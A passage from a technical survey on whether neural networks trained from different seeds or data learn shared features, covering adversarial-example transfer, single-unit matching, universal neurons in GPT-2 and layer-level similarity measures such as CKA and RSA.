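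Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes. In the table, a transfer counts only if the new network gives the attacker's chosen label. The last two columns show how well a network trained on the relabelled images did on clean test images.

| How the images were altered | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
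| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary attack | – | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, limit per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, limit on total length | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, limit per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, limit on total length | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When trained on images with the non-transferring changes, the new network learned the visible shapes and called clean cats "deer", as its training labels implied. Nakkiran concluded that ordinary attacks find features, but that networks also have many "bugs", vulnerabilities that come from the individual classifier rather than the data. He suggested that a network's gradient has one component that reflects real patterns and another that is more or less random.

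He also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that gives the same value on every real image but changes greatly when the image is altered slightly. This function is useful and non-robust, so every data set has non-robust features under the definition, and finding them reveals nothing specific to that data set. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is looser than they would like. They base their case on the relabelling experiment, where such an artificial function would not have helped the new network with clean images.

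Engstrom and colleagues replied that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing the bugs would not remove those. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples do. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the changes that no longer transferred. When they added his data set to their comparison of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

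This reply is mostly convincing, but besides removing shared features, Nakkiran's search favoured changes that raised the other ten networks' confidence in the original class. It may therefore have strengthened the cat-like patterns in a cat image labelled "deer". That would make the shifted labels easier to learn and could account for part of the drop to 2.5%. The near-zero transfer is firmer evidence. Networks that differ only in their starting weights share many sensitive directions, but each also has some of its own.

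### Non-robust patterns inside recognisable ones

A non-robust feature might respond to something unrelated to the object, such as a faint artefact of image collection, or to a small piece of a recognisable pattern, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tried to distinguish these two possibilities. They define a feature as a unit in the last layer before classification.

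They trained networks on relabelled images, so that only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on images meant to contain only robust features. They made each test image by altering a randomly chosen image until a robust network's last layer responded to it as it did to a real test image. (A robust network here is one that has undergone adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples with their correct labels.) If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the networks should have done no better than chance on these images.

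On CIFAR-10, networks trained with randomly chosen wrong labels reached 21% to 23% accuracy, about twice the 10% expected by chance. With a fixed reassignment of labels, visible shapes should push accuracy below chance, but the networks still reached 11% to 14%. On the nine ImageNet groups, where chance is 11.1%, the fixed reassignment gave 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues concluded that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. The CIFAR-10 margin for the fixed reassignment is small, and the conclusion depends on the test images being free of non-robust patterns. But the ImageNet result makes it less likely that networks share only meaningless artefacts.

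### What makes a network vulnerable

Szegedy and colleagues left open why networks are vulnerable at all. One later answer is that networks are trained on too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple model in d dimensions with two classes, one with examples scattered around the centre θ and the other around −θ.

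Suppose θ has 10,000 coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A learner uses the coordinates of a single example from the class centred on θ as the weights of a linear classifier. A new example of that class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its score is almost always positive and its label correct. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1, so an attacker who moves each coordinate of the new example by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000, which flips nearly every label. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, most of the noise cancels and the average size of the weights falls to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, which usually leaves the label correct.

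In this setting, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a robust classifier needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the permitted change per coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, the expected error under attack is close to one half. The proof needs only one perturbation per class, and it does not depend on the classifier, so a shortage of data can leave different classifiers vulnerable to the same perturbations.

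The amount of data needed depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every coordinate is 1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of these values needs far fewer examples. MNIST images are almost black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar rounding step helped there. Adversarial training gave about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted its training images even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Later work by Dan and colleagues, covered in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), examines the reasons for the gap, again for Gaussian data.

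More data may not help with features that are useful but non-robust, since they would still predict the labels in a larger sample. Ilyas and colleagues instead built a version of the CIFAR-10 training images that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. Under a small attack, the new network classified 48.2% of test images correctly, compared with 4.49% for an ordinary network trained on the original images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.25% to 85.4%.

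Overfitting can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule for this task tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 was trained until it fit almost all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to change its answer on nearly every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

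Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much accuracy networks lose as the attack size, ε, increases, across a wider range of architectures and training settings. For small attacks of the usual kinds, the drop in accuracy grew roughly as ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.3 in every network they tried, from linear models to large ImageNet networks.

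Their explanation is that a small attack succeeds when the gap between the two highest class scores is less than some multiple of ε. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, doubling ε doubles the number of images that can be attacked successfully. A network trained on MNIST images with shuffled labels behaved the same way, with the number growing as ε to the power 1.2. This network can't have learned patterns that connect images to their true classes, so a common form of vulnerability isn't evidence that networks have learned the same features.

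How vulnerable a network is varies with its design. Cubuk and colleagues used an automated search to train 9,360 small networks on CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data. Among those with more than 85% accuracy on clean images, accuracy under attack varied by 22 percentage points. It was strongly related to clean accuracy but only weakly to the number of weights. Adding a training penalty for uncertain predictions helped networks resist attacks made for them but gave no significant protection against examples made for other networks.

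### Changing only the seed or only the data

Nakkiran's ordinary attacks provide the comparison between seeds that the 2013 tables lack, because all his networks had the same architecture and training data. A new network gave the attacker's chosen label 52.1% of the time when he limited the change to each pixel, and 82.5% of the time when he limited only the total length of the change. The second limit allowed larger changes overall, which may explain part of the difference. Both rates are high given that he counted only the chosen label as transfer, while the 2013 experiments counted any error.

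An earlier test with MNIST also suggests that vulnerability doesn't come mainly from the quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained twelve networks with different seeds and averaged their predictions, which should have removed most of the vulnerability if such quirks were the main cause. The combined model still misclassified 91.1% of examples made for all twelve networks together and 87.9% of examples made for one of them. These attacks changed each pixel by as much as 0.25, so the result provides little evidence about smaller changes.

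Adversarial training discourages networks from using fragile patterns, so robust networks might resemble one another more than ordinary ones do. Transfer attacks test this only indirectly. Cubuk and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with examples made for an independently trained copy, which lowered its accuracy from 93.2% to 75.0%. Attacking the network directly lowered its accuracy to 50.1%, so the transferred examples caused about 42% as large a drop. For an earlier robust network by Madry and colleagues, the corresponding figure was about 62%. These percentages don't show whether robust networks agree more than ordinary ones, because they can't be compared with Nakkiran's rates, which count only attacks that produce a chosen label.

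There is better evidence that robust networks share features with ordinary ones. Springer and colleagues report that adversarial examples made for robust networks transfer better than those made for standard networks, whether or not the attacker aims for a particular label. This fits their account of entanglement. A change that fools a robust network has to disturb patterns the network relies on, and other networks seem to use those patterns too. Adversarial training also leaves a network's decision boundaries close to those of ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that it increased the average gap between two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, still far less than the attack length of 5.

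The experiment with class averages gives a reason to expect adversarial examples to transfer between networks trained on disjoint subsets of the data. Half of MNIST contains about 3,000 images of each digit. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a pixel's average brightness for a given digit will typically differ by about 0.01 or less between two random halves. The difference between the average 3 and the average 7 is therefore almost the same in both halves, so an attack along that direction should work on networks trained on either one.

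But this doesn't explain why adversarial examples in the 2013 experiment transferred so much less well between networks trained on different halves of the data than between networks trained on the same half. Ilyas and colleagues expect independent samples to yield similar non-robust features, so their account also has trouble explaining the difference if those features belong to the data as a whole. The extra transfer within a half probably comes from patterns peculiar to its images, which would average out in a larger sample.

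## Matching single units between training runs

Adversarial transfer shows that two networks react to some of the same patterns, but not which units react. To find out, researchers compare units directly. In this section, a feature is whatever activates a single unit or, in some studies, a small group of units.

### Two ways to pair units

The researcher runs both networks on the same inputs and records how strongly each unit responds to each one. For a unit with activations x in one network and a unit with activations y in the other, the correlation is

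c = mean[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓσᵧ)

where μ is a unit's average activation and σ its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two units rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It ignores scale, so the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units does no harm. In a convolutional layer, every position in every image counts as a separate input.

Because the order of the units is arbitrary, every unit of one network has to be compared with every unit of the other. Suppose two layers of three units give these correlations:

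| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The simplest rule, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, pairs each unit of A with its best match in B. It gives A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B2, so B1 appears twice and B3 not at all. Matching from B to A gives different pairs, since A1 is the best match for both B1 and B2.

One-to-one matching uses each unit once and maximises the total correlation. The best pairing here is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, which totals 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9. A1 is not paired with B1, its closest counterpart, because A2 has no other good match. Taking the highest remaining correlation at each step would give A1–B1, A3–B2 and A2–B3, which totals 1.5.

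Three units have six possible pairings, but a layer of 96 units has about 10¹⁵⁰, far too many to check. The standard solution is the Hungarian algorithm, which works with a number for each row and each column. In the example, let the rows have the numbers 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the columns 0.2, 0.1 and 0. No correlation in the table is larger than its row's number plus its column's number. A one-to-one pairing uses each row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 1.9. The pairing above reaches that limit, so it must be the best. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until it finds a pairing that reaches the limit, in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. (Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm instead, but in its original form that finds the largest number of pairs and ignores how good they are.)

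### Results for image classifiers

Li and colleagues compared units in the four AlexNet-type classifiers they trained from different starting weights. They correlated the units' activations over the whole ImageNet validation set and reported mainly on one pair of networks. In the first convolutional layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1, and the images that activated them looked almost the same in both networks. The worst-matched units had correlations of only about 0.3.

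Agreement was lower in the later layers. The table gives the share of units in the first network that had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in the second. The last three columns come from a further experiment, in which Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network.

| Layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Error, penalty 10⁻³ | Error, penalty 10⁻¹ |
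|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The choice of correlation seems to matter little. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

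The two pairing rules gave the same pairs for most units with high correlations. Where the pairs differed, those from one-to-one matching were often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may represent the same subspace with different numbers of units. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. Li and colleagues found such groups by clustering the correlations. In one, four units in the first network and three in the second all responded to green objects.

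The prediction experiment tests whether units without a single counterpart have several partial ones. For each unit, Li and colleagues chose the weights that minimise

squared prediction error + λ · Σ|wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight on unit j of the other network. The penalty λ pushes most weights to zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer units in the sum. In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 10⁻³ hardly raised the error. With a slightly stronger penalty, an average of 4.7 units predicted each conv1 unit, with an error of 0.235. In conv2, an average of 2.5 units was enough to do almost as well as all 256.

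Li and colleagues' evidence that networks share subspaces more reliably than single units is much stronger for the first two layers than for the other three. The heaviest penalty probably removes nearly every weight, and the error is then about 0.5, so the unpenalised predictions for conv4 and conv5 are hardly better than no prediction. But this doesn't prove that the networks have little in common in these layers. In conv5, the unpenalised model did worse than the penalised ones even though it could have used the same weights, so either the fitting stopped too early or the model overfitted. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand the poor results in these layers.

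Matched units can also differ in how strongly they activate, which correlation does not measure. In the second layer, a unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27.

### A stricter test of shared subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested the subspace claim more formally and got a much more negative result. They treat each unit's activations as a vector, with one entry per input. A group of units X in one network matches a group Y in the other if weighted sums of the units in Y can approximate every unit in X, and vice versa. The error in each approximation can be at most a fraction ε of the length of the unit's vector.

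Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one. To find it, Wang and colleagues start with all the units of both layers and discard any unit that the other network's remaining units can't rebuild. They repeat this until there are no more units to discard. The similarity score is the proportion of units left.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several VGG and ResNet designs, two common kinds of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The similarity between networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher in layers near the input and, in the more accurate networks, in layers near the output. They attribute this to the shared input and labels. They also looked for matches that don't break down into smaller ones, and found very few that contained only a handful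 of units, even near the input and output.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found close counterparts for many units in conv1 and small predictive groups in conv2. Wang and colleagues' tolerance, ε, may explain part of the disagreement. If two units have an average activation of zero and a correlation of 0.9, reconstructing one from the other leaves an error of √(1 − 0.9²), or 44% of the length of its activation vector. Li and colleagues would count this pair as a good match, but it fails Wang and colleagues' test whenever ε is below 0.44. The two studies also used different architectures, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

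The test can also miss a subspace that two layers share. Suppose two units of one network have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) on four inputs, and two units of another have (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). In both networks, the first unit minus the second gives (1, −1, 0, 0), so the layers have a direction in common. If each network outputs this difference, the two behave identically on these inputs. But each unit mixes the shared direction with a component that the other network lacks. The best reconstruction of any unit from the other network's units has an error of about 82% of that unit's length, so the similarity is zero for any ε below that.

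Johnson (2019) also argues, in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, that two networks can give identical outputs without any match in a hidden layer. The claim is correct, but his example fails as printed because the two networks give different outputs for the input (1, 1). He would also count two hidden layers as structurally similar if their activations span isomorphic subspaces, but this standard is too loose to be useful because any two subspaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic.

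Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned different representations or the measure is poor. Their result is good evidence that separately trained networks rarely have small groups of units that reconstruct each other accurately, but weaker evidence against shared features.

### The universality claim

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) began with recognisable features and looked for them in many networks. In *Zoom In*, they make three claims about neural networks that they call speculative. The third, universality, is that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer, often a single unit, and "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them.

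Olah and colleagues' main examples are curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They found both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They also report that low-level features recur in networks trained on the Places365 scene dataset instead of ImageNet. The recurrence is more impressive because these networks differ in much more than their seeds. But Olah and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal. They don't count how many features recur, and both examples are low-level visual patterns that almost any image classifier could use.

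Olah and colleagues also warn against relying on correlation. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would often be active on the same images despite detecting different things. The researchers would rather identify a feature by several tests, such as drawing artificial curves and checking which angles activate the unit, then look for the same feature and the same connecting weights in other networks. For a curve detector in InceptionV1, they could even write the weights by hand and get similar behaviour. Nobody could do all this for every unit in a large network, so large studies still use correlations.

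If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers who want to explain how networks work could catalogue features once and reuse the catalogue for new networks. If it is mostly false, they would have to study each important network separately.

### Universal units in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted recurring units in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They ran five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different seed, on 100 million tokens. For each size, they correlated every feed-forward unit in one copy with every feed-forward unit in the other four, at any depth. For each pair of GPT-2 medium models, this meant computing nearly ten billion correlations from about 20 trillion activations. Storing that many activations would have been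 inconvenient, so they kept running sums instead.

With so many candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high even if the two models share no particular units. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also correlated each unit with random mixtures of the units in each layer of the other model. These mixtures contain much the same information as the layer but, like the random directions of the 2013 experiments, have no reason to coincide with what training put into single units. They subtracted the best correlation with a mixture from the best correlation with a unit and averaged the difference over the four models:

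excess correlation = average over models of (best match among units − best match among mixtures)

A unit counts as universal if its best matches average more than 0.5 above the baseline. With a baseline of 0.2, a unit whose best matches average 0.8 qualifies, but one whose best matches average 0.6 does not, although it would have had a match by Li and colleagues' standard. The percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

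By this test, 1,253 (about 1.3%) of the 98,304 units in GPT-2 medium were universal. The share was 4.16% for GPT-2 small and 1.26% for Pythia-160M, another language model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal units. But Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the only reason the shares differ.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for universality, and the count depends heavily on where they draw the line. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, counted universal units at three points in the training of GPT-2 small, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through:

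| Training steps | Universal at threshold 0.4 | At threshold 0.5 | At threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Each 0.1 increase in the threshold roughly halves the number of universal units. Even at 0.4, nearly nine in ten units fail the test. These percentages are a little higher than Gurnee and colleagues', perhaps because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four.

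### What the universal units do

Most of the universal units that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear interpretation. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of units that detect one specific thing. The inputs to non-universal units typically followed a bell curve. The most common kind of universal unit responded to a particular word or part of a word and appeared mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a unit responded most to the letter itself and second most to tokens beginning with it. Other universal units responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form such as the plural, or a subject such as medicine.

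Almost all the universal units in the later layers directly raised or lowered the probability of a set of tokens. For example, one unit made years between 1700 and 2050 less likely. Units that raise probabilities became more common after about the middle of the network, and units that lower them became much more common at the very end. This pattern was nearly the same in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, so the distribution of roles was more consistent across copies than the individual units that filled them.

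Many universal units also had near-duplicates within their own model, including 105 that responded to the start of a text. These duplicates are a practical reason to use each unit's best match instead of one-to-one matching. If one model has three units for a word and another has two, one-to-one matching leaves a unit without a proper partner, even though both models have the feature.

Universal units also tend to stay universal during training. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The number of universal units had already reached most of its final value by the first checkpoint, but that was a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show how early they formed.

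To test whether universal units matter, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero. This substantially changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss, with the largest effect in the first layer. Removing non-universal units had little effect. Nandan and colleagues say they removed all of them, which would mean that the model works almost as well without about 95% of its feed-forward units. This surprising result needs confirmation, especially because they describe non-universal units as a control in their methods and don't specify how many they removed. Universal units also have unusually large weights, as Gurnee and colleagues found, so removing one usually takes away a larger contribution to the network than removing an average unit does. The experiment therefore shows that universal units are important, but doesn't establish that their universality is the reason.

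### What a missing match can mean

A unit may have no counterpart in a second network because that network didn't learn the feature. Li and colleagues attribute the low correlations at the tail of each layer to rare features that networks don't always learn.

The second network may also have the feature but spread it over several units that mainly respond to other things. Olah and colleagues found this within a single network, InceptionV1, where one unit detects cars but the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units. If a second network combined cars with birds instead, the matching units would correlate poorly even though both networks detect cars, dogs and birds.

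*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) demonstrates this in small models where the researchers knew the true features. They trained pairs of models from different starting weights to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The models in each pair shared many features, and models with more units shared more. But the two models arranged the shared features differently, and almost every unit's best correlation with a unit in the other model was below 0.5. When the researchers separated the mixed features with sparse autoencoders and matched those instead, agreement rose sharply for the models with 16 and 32 units. Counting matched units here would badly underestimate what the models share.

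A third possibility is that the networks divide a feature differently. Suppose one network has a unit for dogs' heads, while another has one unit for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. If dogs' heads are rare, equally common in both directions and always produce the same activation, the general unit has a correlation of about 0.7 with each specialised unit. If the feature is divided into k equal parts, the correlation is about 1/√k, which is 0.45 for five parts. The sum of the five units would still reproduce the general unit exactly.

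The starting weights can influence how units divide a feature even when the data fully determine what to learn. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks with many more units than the task needs. The units first turn towards the direction to be learned and then grow by different amounts. Predictions from the starting weights correlated with each unit's actual share of the result at 0.948 or higher at every network width. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks should force even single units to agree, but its result is for minimal solutions, which have no surplus units.

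Predicting a unit in one network from several units in the other, as Li and colleagues did, helps separate these cases. If a few units predict it well, the networks probably divide the feature differently. If an accurate prediction needs many units, the feature is probably spread out. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the feature may be missing or may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

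## Comparing whole layers with similarity measures

Matching units fails when two networks spread the same feature over their units in different ways. Comparing whole layers avoids this problem. A similarity measure takes the activations of two layers on the same inputs and computes one number, usually between 0 and 1. It compares the subspaces that the layers span or the ways they arrange the inputs, but it doesn't identify individual features. Sharing features here therefore means sharing a subspace or an arrangement.

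### Four measures

Let X and Y be the two layers' activations on the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. We first subtract each column's average so that every column sums to zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in each layer that correlate best with each other:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weights a and b

It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity is the average correlation across all the pairs. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the similarity, because different weights can undo the map.

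Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Another way to get the same number is to list, for each layer, the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and then take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Rotating, reflecting or reordering a layer's activations doesn't change CKA, and neither does multiplying them all by the same number. Stretching the layer in one direction does.

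Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts from the distance dᵢⱼ between the activations for inputs i and j:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(dᵢⱼ in X, dᵢⱼ in Y), over all pairs of inputs

Some researchers square this correlation. With ordinary straight-line distances, RSA is unaffected by the same changes as CKA.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the set Nᵢ of the k inputs closest to input i:

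mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |Nᵢ(X) ∩ Nᵢ(Y)| / k

Any change that leaves every input with the same neighbours leaves mKNN at 1, even if the distances change a lot.

Suppose a layer of two units gives four inputs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the first into (0.71, 0.71) and the third into (−0.71, 0.71). The distances between inputs stay the same, but each unit now correlates at only 0.71 with its counterpart in the original layer. If we instead double the first unit's activations in the original layer, the inputs lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). YᵀX has 4 and 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so CKA is (16 + 4) / (√8 · √68) = 0.86.

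| Measure | Changes that have no effect | Rotated by 45° | First unit doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching of units | reordering; positive rescaling of single units | 0.71 | 1 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, reordering, uniform rescaling | 1 | 0.86 |
| RSA, straight-line distances, squared | the same as for CKA | 1 | 0.28 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | anything that keeps each input's neighbours | 1 | 0.75 |

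Unit matching and CKA respond to the two changes in opposite ways. Scores from different measures also aren't comparable. In the last column, doubling one unit lowers CKA only to 0.86 but squared RSA to 0.28, so a low RSA score in one study and a high CKA score in another could come from the same pair of networks.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA for neural networks in 2019 and used it to compare image classifiers trained from different starting weights. According to the summary of that work in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020), CKA matched the layers of one network with the corresponding layers of another, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Trained networks were also more alike than untrained ones, even when they had learned from different image collections.

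Mehrer and colleagues used RSA because neuroscientists use it to compare networks with brains and usually test a single network. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a convolutional network with nine layers, on CIFAR-10. The copies received the examples in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. For each layer, the researchers computed the distance between the activations for each pair of 1,000 test images (499,500 pairs). They then measured what they call representational consistency, the squared correlation between the distances in two copies.

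The first layers of the ten copies were highly similar, but average consistency fell to 44% by the last layer. In a second architecture, it fell to 71%. Among ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest in a late layer, at 62%, and then rose to 84% in the layer before the output. Consistency dropped with depth under every distance measure the researchers tried, but the size of the drop varied. The 44% figure is based on correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two activation patterns. With straight-line distance, consistency in the same layer was 74%.

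Most of the disagreement was over distances between images of the same class. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each class and compared only the distances between these ten averages, consistency in the last layer was 88%. Distances within a class were much less consistent. This makes sense because training rewards a classifier for separating cats from dogs, but not for placing one cat closer to a second cat than to a third. The layers that separated the classes best also varied most between seeds.

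Training with 60% dropout raised consistency in the last layer from 44% to 65%. The dropout packed each class more tightly around its average, which was already in much the same place in every network. At 80% dropout, the averages became less consistent, and the benefit shrank.

Mehrer and colleagues also varied the data by splitting CIFAR-10 into two halves with no images in common and training five networks on each. They then compared pairs that had the same starting weights but different training images. In these small classifiers, consistency fell with depth about as much as it did between networks that differed only in their starting weights. The match is approximate, because the networks trained on halves saw half as many images per class as those in the seed comparison. The 2013 experiments on adversarial examples did not include a seed comparison.

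### How much freedom the comparison needs

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, asked what kind of change is needed to turn one network's layer into another's. They trained pairs of ResNet and VGG networks from different seeds on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For each layer, they fitted the best map from one network's activations to the other's, then reported the correlation between the mapped and actual activations on held-out inputs. They did this with any linear map allowed, with maps limited to rotations and reflections (the Procrustes score), and with maps that could only reorder the units.

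Alignment fell with depth whether the networks were matched by arbitrary linear maps, rotations or reordering of units. Rotations did almost as well as arbitrary linear maps, which suggests that two runs arrange the inputs in nearly the same shape but in a different orientation. Reordering did worse, with scores from 0.29 to 0.80 across the layers of a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. When Kapoor and colleagues first rotated one network's activations at random, the range fell to between 0.17 and 0.56. The individual units of the two networks must therefore match more closely than they would if the networks shared only the arrangement of inputs.

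That extra agreement disappeared in vision transformers, where a random rotation did not change the scores for reordering. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to ReLU, because a rotation that keeps all non-negative activations non-negative can only reorder the units. The transformers use a different nonlinearity, which constrains rotation less. This is consistent with Godfrey and colleagues' results from rotating weights ahead of a ReLU. Evidence about matching units in convolutional networks may therefore not apply to transformers.

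More surprisingly, most of the alignment between two runs had appeared by the end of the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. After that, it levelled off or fell slightly. Kapoor and colleagues found the same in networks trained without labels. In copies of the language model Pythia-160M with different seeds, alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, although training continued to 300 billion and the models kept improving.

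Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the inputs and the architecture drive the agreement more than the final solution to the task does. The networks trained without labels support this. For ordinary classifiers, however, the experiment can't separate the influence of the labels from that of the images, because the first pass through ImageNet already contains more than a million labelled images. They also acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes. Mehrer and colleagues' results fit the same timing. Consistency in the last layer of their networks was highest after the first pass, then declined and became stable after about 50 passes, while accuracy rose.

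Agreement also depends on the test inputs. Kapoor and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colours and added noise. The early layers of two runs agreed about as well on these images as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers agreed less. Agreement in the later layers was highest on the kinds of image that the networks still classified well. A similarity score from ordinary test images is therefore a poor guide to whether two runs represent unfamiliar images in the same way.

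### Why the seed studies seem to disagree

Mehrer and colleagues stress substantial differences between individual networks, while Kornblith and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues stress similarity. All three found that networks agree less in layers closer to the output, and much of the remaining conflict comes from how they measured similarity.

Mehrer and colleagues squared their correlations, so a consistency of 44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.67, which would not look unusually low among Kapoor and colleagues' unsquared scores. Kapoor and colleagues also fitted a rotation before comparing activations, whereas RSA with correlation distance is partly sensitive to rotation, because this distance depends on the average activation across a layer's units, which rotation can change. Mehrer and colleagues tested the effect by subtracting each unit's average activation over all the images,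 which raised consistency only slightly.

The measures also differ in how much weight they give to each part of the arrangement. Linear CKA depends most on the directions in which activations vary most. In the late layers of a classifier, these directions probably separate the classes, and Mehrer and colleagues found the positions of the classes to be consistent across networks. Two networks could therefore have a high CKA even if they arranged the images within each class quite differently.

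Matching corresponding layers across networks is an easier test than reaching a high similarity score. A layer can resemble its counterpart in another network more than it resembles that network's other layers, yet still differ from it considerably. Mehrer and colleagues found that, among later layers, neighbouring layers of one network were more alike than the same layer in two networks. Two runs may therefore go through similar stages but end up with different representations.

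### High scores for unrelated layers

A single unusual input can dominate CKA. Suppose a one-unit layer in one network has activations 1, −1, 0 and 0 on four inputs, and a one-unit layer in another network has 0, 0, 1 and −1 on the same inputs. Their CKA is 0. If a fifth input gives an activation of 10 in both layers, CKA rises to 0.95, even though no input has the same nearest neighbour in the two layers.

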